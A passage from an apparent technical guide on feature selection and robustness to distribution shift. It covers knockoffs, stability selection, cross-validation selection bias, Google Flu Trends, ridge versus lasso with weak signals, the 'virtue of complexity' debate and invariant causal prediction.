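The guarantee also requires correct p-values, which standard software does not always produce. Candès and colleagues simulated logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, with 500 cases and 200 features. The p-value of an irrelevant feature should fall below 0.05 in 5% of the simulations, but it did so in 17%.

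### Repeating the selection on random halves

Meinshausen and Bühlmann's *stability selection* doesn't need p-values. It can be added to almost any selection method:

1. Draw a random half of the labelled cases.
2. Run the method on that half, for instance a lasso that stops once it has selected a set number of features.
3. Repeat this about 100 times with new random halves.
4. Keep the features selected in at least a share π of the runs, such as 90%.

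A feature that got in through a few lucky cases will tend to drop out when those cases are in the other half. If each run selects q features on average out of p candidates (q is now a number of features, not a tolerable share), the expected number of false selections is at most

q² / ((2π − 1)p).

With 1,000 candidates, 28 selections per run and π = 0.9, the expected number of false selections is at most 784/800 = 0.98.

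The proof assumes that the method does no worse than random guessing and that all worthless features are equally likely to get in. The second assumption is doubtful in practice, because a worthless feature correlated with a useful one gets in more often than the rest. Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed both assumptions by using the two halves of each random split, but their guarantee covers features that the method would seldom select, whether or not they are worthless. For example, if the method selects 50 of 1,000 features and π is 0.6, the final set will contain on average at most a quarter as many features with below-average selection probability as a single run.

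In the vitamin data, the four top-ranked genes were all unshuffled. When Meinshausen and Bühlmann varied the penalty at random from gene to gene, all six unshuffled genes ranked above every shuffled one.

Despite the name, stability selection can't show whether a feature is stable in deployment, because every random half comes from the same benchmark.

### Comparing each feature with an artificial copy

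Knockoffs, which SGShift uses to avoid wrongly flagging features as changed, were originally a method for selecting features. Barber and Candès (2014), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, introduced them for linear models with at least as many cases as features. Candès and colleagues extended them to any number of features and any form of link to the outcome:

1. Generate an artificial copy of every feature without looking at the outcomes. The copies have to be so faithful that swapping any features with their copies would leave the joint distribution of features and copies unchanged.
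2. Train a predictor, such as a lasso, on the features and copies together.
3. For each feature, compute W, the absolute size of its coefficient minus that of its copy's coefficient.
4. Choose a tolerable share of false discoveries, and find the smallest threshold t at which (1 + the number of features with W ≤ −t) divided by (the number with W ≥ t) is no larger than that share. Keep the features with W ≥ t.

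A worthless feature is no more useful to the predictor than its copy, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W below −t therefore estimates how many worthless ones have W above t. If 40 features are above t and three are below −t, the estimated share of false discoveries is (1 + 3)/40 = 10%. Because of the added 1, a limit of 10% allows either no selections or at least ten.

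The expected share of false discoveries then stays within the limit for any number of cases, however the outcome depends on the features. A feature is "worthless" here if it adds nothing once all the others are known, which is a more useful meaning than in single-feature tests. But the proof assumes that the features' joint distribution is known exactly. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (Barber, Candès and Samworth, 2018) showed that the rate of false discoveries rises in proportion to the errors in estimating how each feature depends on the others. Estimating this dependence doesn't require outcomes, so unlabelled cases, which are often plentiful, can help.

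Candès and colleagues applied knockoffs to genetic data on Crohn's disease and made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis of the same data.

### When several features measure the same thing

Suppose an outcome depends on ten independent quantities, and the benchmark has two equally good measurements of each, with a correlation of 0.95 between them. A lasso that keeps one measurement from each pair will keep whichever happens to fit the sample slightly better, so it could return any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets. Two samples from the same population would give the same set about once in a thousand tries, and on average the two sets would share five of their ten features.

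With the same weights, though, the predictions from any two of these feature sets have a correlation of at least 0.95. The list of selected features can therefore change almost completely from one sample to the next while accuracy stays the same, so a feature's absence from the list is weak evidence that it is useless.

Benjamini–Hochberg with single-feature tests tends to keep both measurements in such a pair. Stability selection picks each measurement in about half of its runs, so both can miss a 60% threshold even if every run selects one of them. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) stresses that the method is only as good as its ranking of the features, and here the ranking is misleading. Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention the remedy of counting how often a run selects at least one member of a related group.

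Knockoffs lose power because a faithful copy of one measurement must also resemble the other. In this example, the copy would have a correlation of about 0.9 with its original, so it is hard for the original to predict the outcome clearly better than the copy does. Candès and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the outcome depends on X₁ + X₂ and the benchmark also includes X₃ = X₁ − X₂. Any two of the three features determine the sum, so none of them adds anything to the other two, and all three are worthless by the definition above.

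On the benchmark, it doesn't matter which feature in a pair the predictor uses, but it may matter a great deal in deployment if one of them goes missing or changes. Someone who knows how clinics record each feature should therefore choose between them, instead of leaving the choice to chance variation in the sample.

### Selecting features before cross-validation

A common mistake is to select features using all the cases and then cross-validate a predictor that uses only those features. This invalidates the cross-validation, even when all the data come from the same conditions, because the selection has already used the outcomes of cases that are supposed to be held out. In the example with 1,000 noise features, the 50 that passed did so partly because they fit the cases that later serve as the test.

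Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, measured selection bias on two well-known cancer data sets. One had 62 colon tissue samples with 2,000 genes each, and the other had 72 samples from leukaemia patients with 7,129 genes each. Published studies had reported near-perfect classification with only two or three genes. When Ambroise and McLachlan ran cross-validation inside the search for genes, as some of those studies had done, three genes gave an error of 6.5% on the colon data and 0% on the leukaemia data. When they repeated the whole selection within each round of cross-validation, using only that round's training cases, the errors were about 15% and 5%.

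They then shuffled the labels of the colon samples so that no gene could carry information about the labels. With 128 selected genes, the faulty method still gave an average error close to zero, while the correct method gave 40% to 45%, about the same as guessing.

A separate test set doesn't help if it played any part in the selection. One of the earlier studies chose its genes using all the samples, and only then split the samples at random into training and test sets 200 times. The correct procedure is to treat selection as part of training and repeat it from scratch on each training set. The selected genes will usually differ between splits, so the result estimates how well the whole procedure works, rather than how well any one list of genes works.

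### Google Flu Trends as a screening failure

Google Flu Trends did worse than simply repeating the latest official flu figure. Google's engineers had screened 50 million search terms to find those that best matched 1,152 data points from the official statistics. Some of the best matches concerned high-school basketball, which shares its winter season with flu. The engineers removed such terms by hand. David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy and two co-authors argue in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that these matches should have been a warning that the method was overfitting.

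The evidence was weaker than the number of data points makes it look. Flu figures change slowly and follow the seasons, so a few years of them contain far fewer than 1,152 independent observations. With 1,152 independent observations, the best of 50 million pure-noise series would have a correlation of only about 0.17, but with ten it would have a correlation of about 0.99.

Better p-values would not have solved the whole problem, because basketball searches really do rise when flu does. But flu doesn't cause the rise, so the correlation fails when flu arrives at another time of year. The model missed the 2009 outbreak for this reason, so the error was a failure of screening.

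The later errors look different because they were nearly all in one direction. From August 2011, the updated model's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. They were more than 50% too high in the 2011–2012 season and, at one point in the next season, more than double the official figure. Chance fits should produce errors in both directions, so this long run of overestimates suggests that something had changed.

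Lazer and his co-authors suspect that Google's own changes to its search engine led to the overestimates. They point out that a media panic about flu, which many people blamed, can't explain more than two years of overestimates. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or a cough. Both changes could have increased flu-related searches without any increase in flu. Searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell flu from a cold closely followed the model's errors. The evidence is indirect, however, because Google never published the 45 search terms in the original model.

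The searches still contained useful information. In the paper's comparison, the average error was 0.486 percentage points for Google Flu Trends and 0.311 for a forecast based on older official figures and the time of year. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232.

Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze wrote a letter responding to the paper. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues replied in *Twitter* (2014) that not all big-data projects have the problems of Google Flu Trends and that these problems are not inherent to the field.

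### Can newer models do the screening?

Some tabular foundation models appear to ignore useless features without a separate screening step. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, tested one, TabPFN, on artificial tables with 1,500 training cases and two informative features. They added random features until there were 512 in total, and the AUROC stayed high and stable. It also stayed high when up to 128 of the 512 features were nonlinear transformations of the informative ones. Measures of attention, the weight the network gives each input, still ranked the two informative features first.

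This was a fairly easy test. The two informative features were very strong, giving an AUROC of 0.974 alongside only six random features, and the best of 510 noise features would have a correlation of only about 0.08 with the outcome in 1,500 cases. A table with 200 cases and dozens of weak features would be much harder. *TabICLv2* (2026) reports robustness to wrong outcomes rather than to useless features. When random labels replaced up to half of the training labels in six real data sets, its model tended to lose less accuracy than tree-based methods did.

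Language models can instead select features by their names and descriptions. A model trained on medical text might identify a relevant test without any labelled cases, so chance patterns in the benchmark's outcomes could not affect its choice. *LLM-FS-Agent* (2025) describes earlier work in which sufficiently large models selected features about as well as methods that use the data, although smaller models did not. *LLM4FS*, however, found that language models still had difficulty matching the traditional methods.

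The most detailed comparison is more recent. Memar, Wang and Agah (2026), in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, gave two language models the names and summary statistics of the features in six data sets, then trained boosted trees on the features that the models selected. These are the averages for three yes-or-no tasks and three tasks with numerical outcomes. R² is the share of the outcome's variation that the predictions account for:

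| Selection method | Features kept | AUROC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.909 | 0.701 |
| Lasso | 67% | 0.910 | 0.620 |
| Importance in boosted trees | 49% | 0.897 | 0.689 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 61% | 0.878 | 0.682 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 30% | 0.819 | 0.571 |

The traditional methods' scores in the table are inflated because Memar and colleagues ran these methods on each full data set before splitting off the test cases, the mistake that Ambroise and McLachlan described. But in a control, they ran the traditional methods on only the training cases and kept about a third of the features, and the methods still generally beat the 7-billion-parameter models. Further training of the small model, with a reward for selections that led to good predictions, raised its R² to 0.596 but lowered its AUROC to 0.799.

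The small model used the meanings of the feature names. When the researchers replaced the names with anonymous labels and held the number of selected features fixed, R² fell by 0.196. It fell by 0.161 when they shuffled the names among the features. On the yes-or-no tasks, the same changes lowered AUROC by only 0.016 and 0.008, respectively.

Both language models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do. The test cases also came from the same data sets as the training cases, so a selector that rejected blood-culture orders would have scored lower even though rejecting them would have been right on a ward.

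## Choosing between a few strong features and many weak ones

Screening can leave anything from one feature to several hundred. A *sparse* model gives weight to only a few of them, while a *dense* model gives some weight to nearly all. The signal itself is also called sparse if a few features carry it and dense if it is spread thinly over many. The choice between a sparse and a dense model affects accuracy on the benchmark and how much accuracy is lost when a feature's relationship with the outcome no longer holds in deployment.

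### Shrinking instead of deleting

The standard dense method is ridge regression. It differs from the lasso only in its penalty, which uses the squares of the coefficients:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ².

The coefficients that minimise this are β = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X is the table of features, y the list of outcomes and I the identity matrix. If the features are uncorrelated and the squared values of each sum to 1, ridge divides every unpenalised coefficient by 1 + λ. In the earlier example, the lasso turned coefficients of 0.8, −0.3 and 0.1 into 0.6, −0.1 and 0. Ridge with λ = 0.25 turns them into 0.64, −0.24 and 0.08. The lasso sets small coefficients to zero because it subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each, whereas ridge shrinks them all by the same proportion.

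Ridge also handles duplicate measurements better than the lasso, which tends to keep only one of them. Ridge splits the weight equally between two identical measurements, so if one goes missing in deployment, the predictor can still use the other, which carries half the weight.

Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, worked out how strong the ridge penalty should be if every feature has its own small random effect. For standardised features, the best λ is the number of features times the noise variance, divided by the variance that the features explain together. So ridge should shrink harder when there are more features or the signal is weaker. They point out that dense methods have worked well for classifying documents by word counts, where features far outnumber cases.

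### A hundred weak features

Suppose 100 independent features each have a correlation of 0.05 with the outcome. One such feature explains only 0.05² = 0.25% of the outcome's variance, but all 100 together explain 25%.

Now suppose the benchmark has 400 labelled cases. A test at the 5% level passes features whose measured correlation is beyond about ±0.098. Sampling error typically moves a measured correlation by about 0.05, so each feature has a 17% chance of passing, and about 17 will pass. Even with the correct weights, those 17 together explain about 4% of the variance.

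In practice the weights will be wrong too. A feature with a true correlation of 0.05 is selected only if its correlation in the sample is higher by chance, and the selected features have an average measured correlation of about 0.125. Using these inflated values as weights will produce larger squared errors than predicting the average outcome every time.

The table gives the approximate share of variance that each method would explain in new cases from the same conditions:

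| Method | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Equal weights, with the direction of every link known | 25% |
| Ridge with the best penalty | 13% |
| Equal weights, with directions estimated from the 400 cases | 12% |
| Lasso with the best penalty | 8% |
| Regression on all 100 features without a penalty | 0% |
| Only the features that pass the test, weighted by their measured correlations | −6% |

Knowing whether each feature's effect is positive or negative helps more here than any choice of algorithm. A clinician who can say whether a high value on each laboratory test is good or bad would nearly double what ridge regression extracts from the data.

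The example favors dense methods because all 100 features are equally useful. If one feature had a correlation of 0.5 and the other 99 were noise, the total signal would be the same, and ridge would still explain about 13% of the variance. Any sensible test would find the one good feature, and a model using only that feature would explain nearly the full 25%.

This asymmetry is behind the "bet on sparsity", a well-known recommendation to use methods that do well on sparse problems because no method does well on dense ones. *Optimal Estimation and Prediction for Dense Signals in High-Dimensional Linear Models* (Dicker, 2012) quotes this advice from earlier work, and its own result supports the claim about dense problems. When the signal may be spread over all the features, ridge has essentially the lowest worst-case error of any method in large problems, but that error vanishes only if cases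 greatly outnumber features. Ridge can still be the best method available when its error is large, as it is in the table if nobody knows the directions.

### What happens when links break

If half of the 100 weak features lose their link to the outcome in deployment, the correlation between their equally weighted sum and the outcome falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If a rule instead uses one strong feature with a correlation of 0.5, its correlation either stays at 0.5 or falls to zero.

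If every link has an even chance of vanishing, both rules have an average correlation of 0.25 in deployment, but spreading the weight makes the result more predictable. If the links fail independently, the sum's correlation will be between 0.20 and 0.30 about 95% of the time.

Independence is hard to satisfy, however. The four kinds of order in the sepsis records, for example, all depend on a doctor's suspicion. A model's safety depends on how many separate things would have to go wrong for it to fail, so spreading weight over all four is no safer than using one.

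Halving the correlation from 0.5 to 0.25 also makes the forecasts no more accurate, in mean squared error, than predicting the average every time. If the outcome has variance 1 and the correlation in deployment is ρ, forecasts scaled for a correlation of 0.5 have a mean squared error of 1.25 − ρ. At ρ = 0.25 the error is 1, the same as for predicting the average. The sum still ranks cases usefully, but its forecasts are too extreme. Halving all the weights would reduce the error to 0.94.

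### When the lasso does worse than ignoring everything

Real signals can be much weaker than in this example. In *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?*, Shen and Xiu (2025) studied the extreme case. They compared methods with a "zero predictor", which ignores all features and predicts a fixed baseline. They call signals weak if even the best possible method's relative advantage over the zero predictor shrinks to zero as the data grow. A small absolute advantage remains, and they worked out which methods achieve it.

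Ridge regression beats the zero predictor if its penalty is strong enough, and cross-validation finds nearly the best penalty. The lasso doesn't beat the zero predictor at any penalty, and can only tie it by removing every feature. The lasso falls behind because of the useless features it selects. It also misses useful features, but so does the zero predictor.

Shen and Xiu show in a simplified model that the lasso performs poorly even when only one feature matters, if that feature is weak enough. So a poor result from the lasso does not show that many features matter, because it may only mean that no feature matters much.

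Simulations tested the theory on data with 500 cases and 300 features, repeated 1,000 times. When the features explained 5% of the variance and a fifth of them mattered, ridge beat the zero predictor in more than three quarters of the runs. The lasso dropped every feature in 360 runs and did worse than the zero predictor in at least a quarter. When the features explained 50% of the variance, both methods easily beat the zero predictor, and the lasso did better than ridge.

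Tree methods showed a similar split. A random forest, which averages many trees trained separately on resampled cases, used all 300 features on average and usually beat the zero predictor when signals were weak. Boosted trees used about 28 features and performed poorly, so their good record in TableShift may not carry over to very noisy outcomes.

Shen and Xiu then turned to six economic data sets, two of them with two baselines each. The numbers are out-of-sample R², the percentage by which a method reduces the baseline's squared error. A negative number means that the features made the predictions worse:

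| Outcome | Ridge | Lasso | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly return of the US stock market | 0.80 | −12.19 | 1.30 | −14.21 |
| Monthly returns of individual stocks | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| Industrial production, against its average | 15.29 | 15.40 | 25.04 | 16.44 |
| Industrial production, against a forecast from its own past | 3.49 | 3.69 | 9.08 | 1.11 |
| Economic growth of 90 countries | 6.58 | −14.58 | 9.03 | 1.28 |
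| Murder rates in US states | 0.48 | −1.01 | −1.75 | −5.07 |
| Court rulings on seized property, against their average | 26.27 | 20.37 | 27.69 | 16.44 |
| Court rulings, against a baseline that uses case numbers | 1.89 | −3.43 | 2.86 | −6.45 |

The paper's results are more mixed than Chicago Booth's summary for general readers, *Turning Weak Signals into Strong Predictions*, which describes ridge as consistently more accurate than the lasso where weak signals dominate. On industrial production, the lasso matched ridge or was slightly ahead. The lasso's very poor score on economic growth came from a few extreme splits of the data, and without them it was −0.56. Some of ridge's good results are also fragile. Its 0.48 for murder rates is an average over splits whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.84, and its stock market figure is based on 57 yearly forecasts.

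The court rulings show how a strong signal can hide a weak one. Every method did well compared with simply predicting the average. Once the baseline included the number of such cases each court had decided, little was left to explain. The lasso then did worse than the baseline alone, while ridge still improved on it slightly. One way to use both kinds of signal is to estimate a few strong features without a penalty and apply ridge to all the others. Shen and Xiu prove that adding the ridge step helps, under much the same conditions as before.

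An outcome can be much more predictable than small scores like these suggest. With weak signals, uncorrelated features and as many cases as features, ridge's out-of-sample R² is roughly the square of the share of variance that the true weights would explain. If the true weights would explain 5%, ridge would score about 0.25%.

### The case for very simple rules

Psychologists took a different approach to the same problem and stopped estimating weights. In 1979 Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that people who know which features matter, and in which direction, can often just standardise them and add them up. In one of his examples, the task was to predict how professors would later rate graduate students from the students' earlier grades, their test scores and the quality of their college. The equally weighted sum had a correlation of 0.48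 with the ratings, compared with 0.38 for regression weights on new cases and 0.19 for the admissions committee's own judgments. Regression did better in another example, where the task was to tell neurotic from psychotic patients by a personality test, with a correlation of 0.46 against 0.34 for equal weights. That sample was much larger, so the estimated weights had less error.

Dawes's rule is simple to fit but uses every feature. Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein went further with "take the best", a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some outcome, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. It works through yes-or-no features in order of how often each one has pointed the right way:

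1. Look at the best feature. If one city has it and the other doesn't, choose accordingly and stop.
2. If the feature doesn't distinguish the cities, go to the next best.
3. If none of them does, guess.

*How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1999) tested take-the-best on 20 data sets. On the half of the data used for fitting, regression got 77% of the comparisons right and take-the-best got 75%. On the other half, regression dropped to 68% and take-the-best to 71%, while equal weights got 69%. On average, take-the-best used 2.4 of the 7.7 available features.

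A one-reason rule chooses between two options using the first feature that distinguishes them. It does as well as a weighted sum of all the features when each feature's correct weight exceeds all the later ones combined, as with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, because the later features can never reverse the choice. Equal weights do well when features are similar in strength, their directions are known and labelled cases are scarce. Regression matches the accuracy of equal weights once there are enough labelled cases.

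However, the regression in these comparisons was a weak baseline because it had no penalty. The same method explained 0% in the example with 100 features. *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) proved that equal weights and take the best are both limiting cases of Bayesian regression, with priors so strong that they overwhelm the data. In the paper's simulations, moderately strong priors beat both extremes. That favours something like ridge over either simple rule, at least for someone with a computer and enough cases to tune the penalty.

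Both sets of tests also drew their new cases from the same data as the old ones, so they show that simple rules resist chance, but not that they resist a change in conditions. The benchmark rule in the two-feature example was in effect a one-reason rule, because it always followed B, and it failed when B's link changed. The rule that beat Google Flu Trends also relied on one reason, the latest official figure, but that figure did not depend on what people typed into a search engine.

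### Twelve thousand terms and twelve months of data

Some financial economists recommend the largest model a computer can handle, the opposite extreme from one-reason rules. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Malamud, Kelly and Zhou, 2024) argues that simple models severely understate how predictable stock returns are.

*The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, 2025), a set of slides, describes a method that starts with 15 features, such as interest rates, dividend yields and last month's return. The method multiplies the features by random weights, adds them up and takes the sine of the total, repeating this up to 12,000 times with new weights. Ridge regression then predicts next month's stock market return from the resulting terms, using only the past 12 months as training data. A trading strategy based on these forecasts had an annual Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free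 rate, divided by its volatility) of about 0.4.

Forecasts hold up even with 1,000 terms per observation, although standard textbook theory predicts they would be very poor. Kelly's explanation is that forecasts are worst when there are about as many terms as observations, because only one set of coefficients then fits the training data exactly, and those coefficients tend to be very large. With more terms, many sets fit exactly, and ridge regression with a tiny penalty picks the one with the smallest coefficients. The more terms there are, the smaller those coefficients can be and the steadier the forecasts. Kelly advises researchers to "use the largest P you can compute", where P is the number of terms.

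The critics mostly accept that such a model can avoid disaster. They deny that it has learned anything from 12 months of data.

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, shows that when a model has more terms than observations, its forecast is a weighted average of the 12 past returns. A past month gets more weight if its features resemble today's. Interest rates and dividend yields move slowly, so the most similar months are nearly always the latest ones. The model therefore produces a momentum strategy, which is a bet that recent returns will continue, even if returns have no momentum. The bet is smaller when the features have been volatile.

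Nagel tested this in two ways. The first test altered the returns so that they tended to reverse. A model that learned from the data should have stopped betting on momentum, but this one continued and lost money. Its information ratio, which measures performance beyond what the market's movements explain, fell from 0.255 to −0.193. The second test randomly flipped the signs of the features' monthly surprises, which removes much of the features' information about returns but preserves their slow movement and changing volatility. The ratio fell only slightly, from 0.255 to 0.228.

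Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion by a different method in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*. When they add an intercept, which the original model lacked, and centre the terms, the forecasts become close to the average return of the past 12 months. Elmore and Strauss (2025) likewise found a 97.5% correlation between that average and the forecasts of a heavily penalised model.

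The number of terms is a poor measure of such a model's complexity. Guo and colleagues use the *effective degrees of freedom*, which count how many coefficients' worth of freedom the penalty leaves:

1 + Σⱼ dⱼ / (dⱼ + z),

where z is the penalty and the dⱼ are the variances of the terms along their independent directions. A huge penalty brings this down to 1, for the intercept alone. When cross-validation chose the penalty, the median was 2.49, for a model with 12,000 terms.

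A bigger model can perform better even when none of its terms is informative, so improvement with size is not evidence of a signal. If there are γ uninformative terms per observation, fitting them without a penalty adds σ²/(γ − 1) to the unavoidable error σ². The added error is 10σ² at γ = 1.1, σ² at γ = 2 and about σ²/1,000 at γ = 1,000. It falls because the model's predictions get closer to the average as the model grows.

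The strategy's record fits this account. From 1931 to 1974, Guo and colleagues' version had a Sharpe ratio of 0.55, compared with 0.46 for holding the market. From 1975 to 2020, its ratio was 0.35, compared with 0.56 for the market. The 12-month average performed about the same as the model in both periods. When the researchers paired the returns with features from randomly chosen other periods, two thirds of the scrambled versions did better than the real one.

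Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or findings, and they themselves distinguish "nominal" from "effective" complexity. Nagel describes two of their answers. The first responds to a critic who found that the advantage of large models disappears if the forecasts from different random draws are averaged before scoring. Kelly and Malamud answer that an average of many small models is itself a complex model, which seems fair. The second is a placebo test in which the strategy failed when they gave it artificial features. Nagel objects that those features had constant volatility, so the test removed the volatility timing along with the information.

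*Virtue of Complexity* (2025), a Korean slide deck on the debate, reports the defence that the intercept was left out to stop the model from learning the familiar momentum effect. If that was the aim, it did not work, since Guo and colleagues trace the original model's success to its correlation with the historical average, which came in through the uncentred terms.

The critics have the better evidence on whether the model learned from 12 months of data, and Nagel's reversal test is the strongest part of it. Their criticism does not refute the general case for large penalised models. Nagel calls its rationale sound, and notes that similar models of individual stocks do better with 30 years of data than with one, as they should if they learn. The stock market model, by contrast, did better with one year than with longer periods. The dispute is also little help in deciding whether to use 100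 weak features instead of five, because the model's 12,000 terms all come from the same 15 measurements, so they add flexibility but no new information.

### How to choose, and how to find out that the choice was wrong

*The Risk of Machine Learning* (2017) compares the methods across different patterns of effects. Ridge does best when no effect is exactly zero and most are small. Keeping only the features that pass a test does best when many effects are zero and the others stand well clear of them. The lasso is seldom far behind, which may explain its popularity. Since nobody sees the true effects, a practical procedure is to try both kinds of model and let the data object:

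1. Start with a trivial forecast, such as the average or the latest value. Anything that can't beat it is not worth using.
2. Fit ridge to all the features that passed the checks on recording and availability, and fit a sparse model as well. Choose the penalties and the features afresh within each training set.
3. If labelled cases are scarce and someone knows the directions of the links, add an equally weighted sum to the comparison.
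4. If a few features stand out, estimate those without a penalty and apply ridge to the rest.
5. Group the features by what could break them, such as one laboratory, one software system or one doctor's suspicion. Replace each group in turn with its averages and see how far accuracy falls.

When the scores are close, the last step should decide. A model that would perform badly if one group of features stopped being predictive needs very good evidence that the group will stay predictive in deployment. If the sparse model also passes that test, it has a practical advantage, because someone can find out how each of its five features is recorded, which nobody will do for 500.

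A sparse model was the wrong choice if the discarded features can predict its errors. One way to check is to fit a ridge regression from those features to the model's errors on the training cases, then see whether this correction reduces the error on held-out cases. A dense model was the wrong choice if it does as well when the outcomes are shuffled across cases, or if keeping only its five largest weights improves its predictions on held-out cases.

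None of these checks can reveal a link between a feature and the outcome that breaks only in deployment, but a modest number of labelled deployment cases can reveal a large drop in correlation. If the correlation between the sum of 100 features and the outcome has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25, 100 labelled cases will usually show it, because the standard error of the measured correlation is only about 0.09.

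## Testing whether a feature's link to the outcome holds across settings

A feature can pass every check so far and still fail in deployment, because most of those checks use data from a single setting. Labelled cases from several hospitals, regions or years make it possible to also test whether the feature predicts the outcome in the same way in all of them. Much of the research on this test starts from the idea that the causes of an outcome are the features most likely to pass.

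### Why causes should be stable

Smoking damages the lungs, and lung damage shows up in a breath test. If a clinic replaces its breath-test machine with a less accurate one, doctors learn less about the lungs from the result, but smoking does as much damage as before. So smoking history is a stable feature and the test is an unstable one, even though the test may be a much better predictor.

Let X₁ measure smoking, Y the lung damage and X₂ the test result, and suppose that

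Y = X₁ + e and X₂ = Y + u.

Here e is everything else that affects the lungs, and u is the test's error. Both average zero and are independent of each other and of X₁. In the benchmark, Var(e) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.25. Smoking alone predicts Y with a mean squared error of 1.00. The test is four times as precise, so the best rule, 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂, gives it four times the weight. The rule's error is 0.2e − 0.8u, so its mean squared error is 0.04 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.20.

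If a worse machine raises Var(u) to 4, the rule's error rises to 0.04 + 0.64 × 4 = 2.60, while the error of smoking alone stays at 1.00. The rule predicts better than smoking alone until Var(u) passes 1.5, six times its benchmark value. A machine that always reads too high by m adds 0.64m² to the error, so the rule does worse than smoking alone once m exceeds about 1.12, more than twice the machine's typical error of 0.5.

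The argument for using only causes assumes that changes can be arbitrarily large. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss a nearly identical example in which an outside change may set X₂ to any value. In that case, only the rule that uses X₁ alone has a finite worst-case error.

This argument holds only if the features include all the direct causes of the outcome and nothing changes how those causes produce it. A new drug that repairs lungs, for example, would weaken the link between smoking and lung damage.

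### Searching for sets of features that pass in every setting

Usually nobody knows which features are causes. *Invariant causal prediction*, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) introduced in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, tries to find them by comparing settings. Their faster version works as follows:

1. List every possible set of features, including the empty set.
2. For each set, fit one linear regression of the outcome to the pooled data from all settings.
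3. Test whether the regression's errors have the same mean and variance in each setting as in the others. Reject the set if the p-value, corrected for the number of settings, is below a chosen level α, such as 5%.
4. Keep only the features that appear in every set that passed.

With probability at least 1 − α, every feature in the result is a cause. This holds because the true set of causes is one of the sets tested, and a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. When the true set passes, any feature that appears in every passing set must be in it. The quick test in step 3 is only approximately valid, because it ignores the sampling error in the regression coefficients. A slower version compares predictions across settings and is exact for normally distributed errors.

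Suppose that the benchmark covers two clinics with unlimited data. The first has Var(X₁) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.25. What the procedure finds depends on how the second clinic differs:

| Difference in the second clinic | Sets that pass | Features kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | All four | None |
| A noisier test, Var(u) = 4 | The empty set; X₁ | None |
| More varied smoking, Var(X₁) = 3 | X₁; X₁ with X₂ | X₁ |
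| Both | X₁ | X₁ |

In the second row, the data plainly show that the test has changed, but the procedure still keeps no features. Lung damage has the same distribution in both clinics, so the empty set passes, and no feature can then be common to every passing set. In the third row, X₁ with X₂ passes because neither clinic has had trouble with its machine. A pass is evidence only about the kinds of change present in the settings. Someone who needs a predictor should look at the whole list of passing sets, since they may have few or no features in common.

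Peters and colleagues give an example from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied much more in these experiments than in undisturbed cells, so the empty set failed. Once they took the activity of a second gene into account, the difference was no longer significant, so the set containing only the second gene passed.

The choice of settings matters more than the choice of test. Peters and colleagues allow researchers to split a single data set into settings, provided the variable used for the split is not an effect of the outcome. Splitting patients by date of admission would be fine, but splitting them by whether they later went to intensive care would break the guarantee. The settings should also differ from each other in the way that deployment will differ from them. For example, blood-culture orders may predict sepsis equally well in the finished records of 20 hospitals,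 in which case they would pass the test but still be useless on a ward.

The number of sets is another problem, since 20 features form about a million sets and 1,000 form about 10³⁰¹. Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the sets or first using the lasso to narrow the list of features. If the screening keeps all the causes with probability at least 1 − α, the overall guarantee weakens only to 1 − 2α. That condition is doubtful when a symptom predicts the outcome much better than a cause does. In the lung example, the lasso could easily drop smoking, which has a weight of only 0.2 when the test is in the model.

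### Learning stable features from images

Searching through sets of features makes little sense for images, because no single pixel causes a picture to show a cow. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a collection in which cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. Green predicts cows in both countries, but the strength of the link varies, which is a reason to distrust it. Most training pools and shuffles the pictures, which hides this variation.

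Their method, *invariant risk minimisation*, looks for a way of processing the input such that the same final predictor is the best one in every setting. In practice it trains a network Φ to minimise

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ (dRₑ(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)² ],

where Rₑ is the average error in setting e and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The number w multiplies the network's output. If multiplying by slightly more or less than 1 would reduce the error in some setting, the network is not at its best there and pays a penalty.

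In the two clinics with Var(u) = 0.25 and Var(u) = 4, the derivative for the rule 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂ is 2(0.64 Var(u) − 0.16). It is zero in the first clinic, where the rule is optimal, and 4.8 in the second, so the penalty there is about 23. A rule that uses smoking alone has a penalty of zero in both clinics, so the method chooses it when λ is large enough. On the coloured digits, the method got 66.9% right in the test, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary network.

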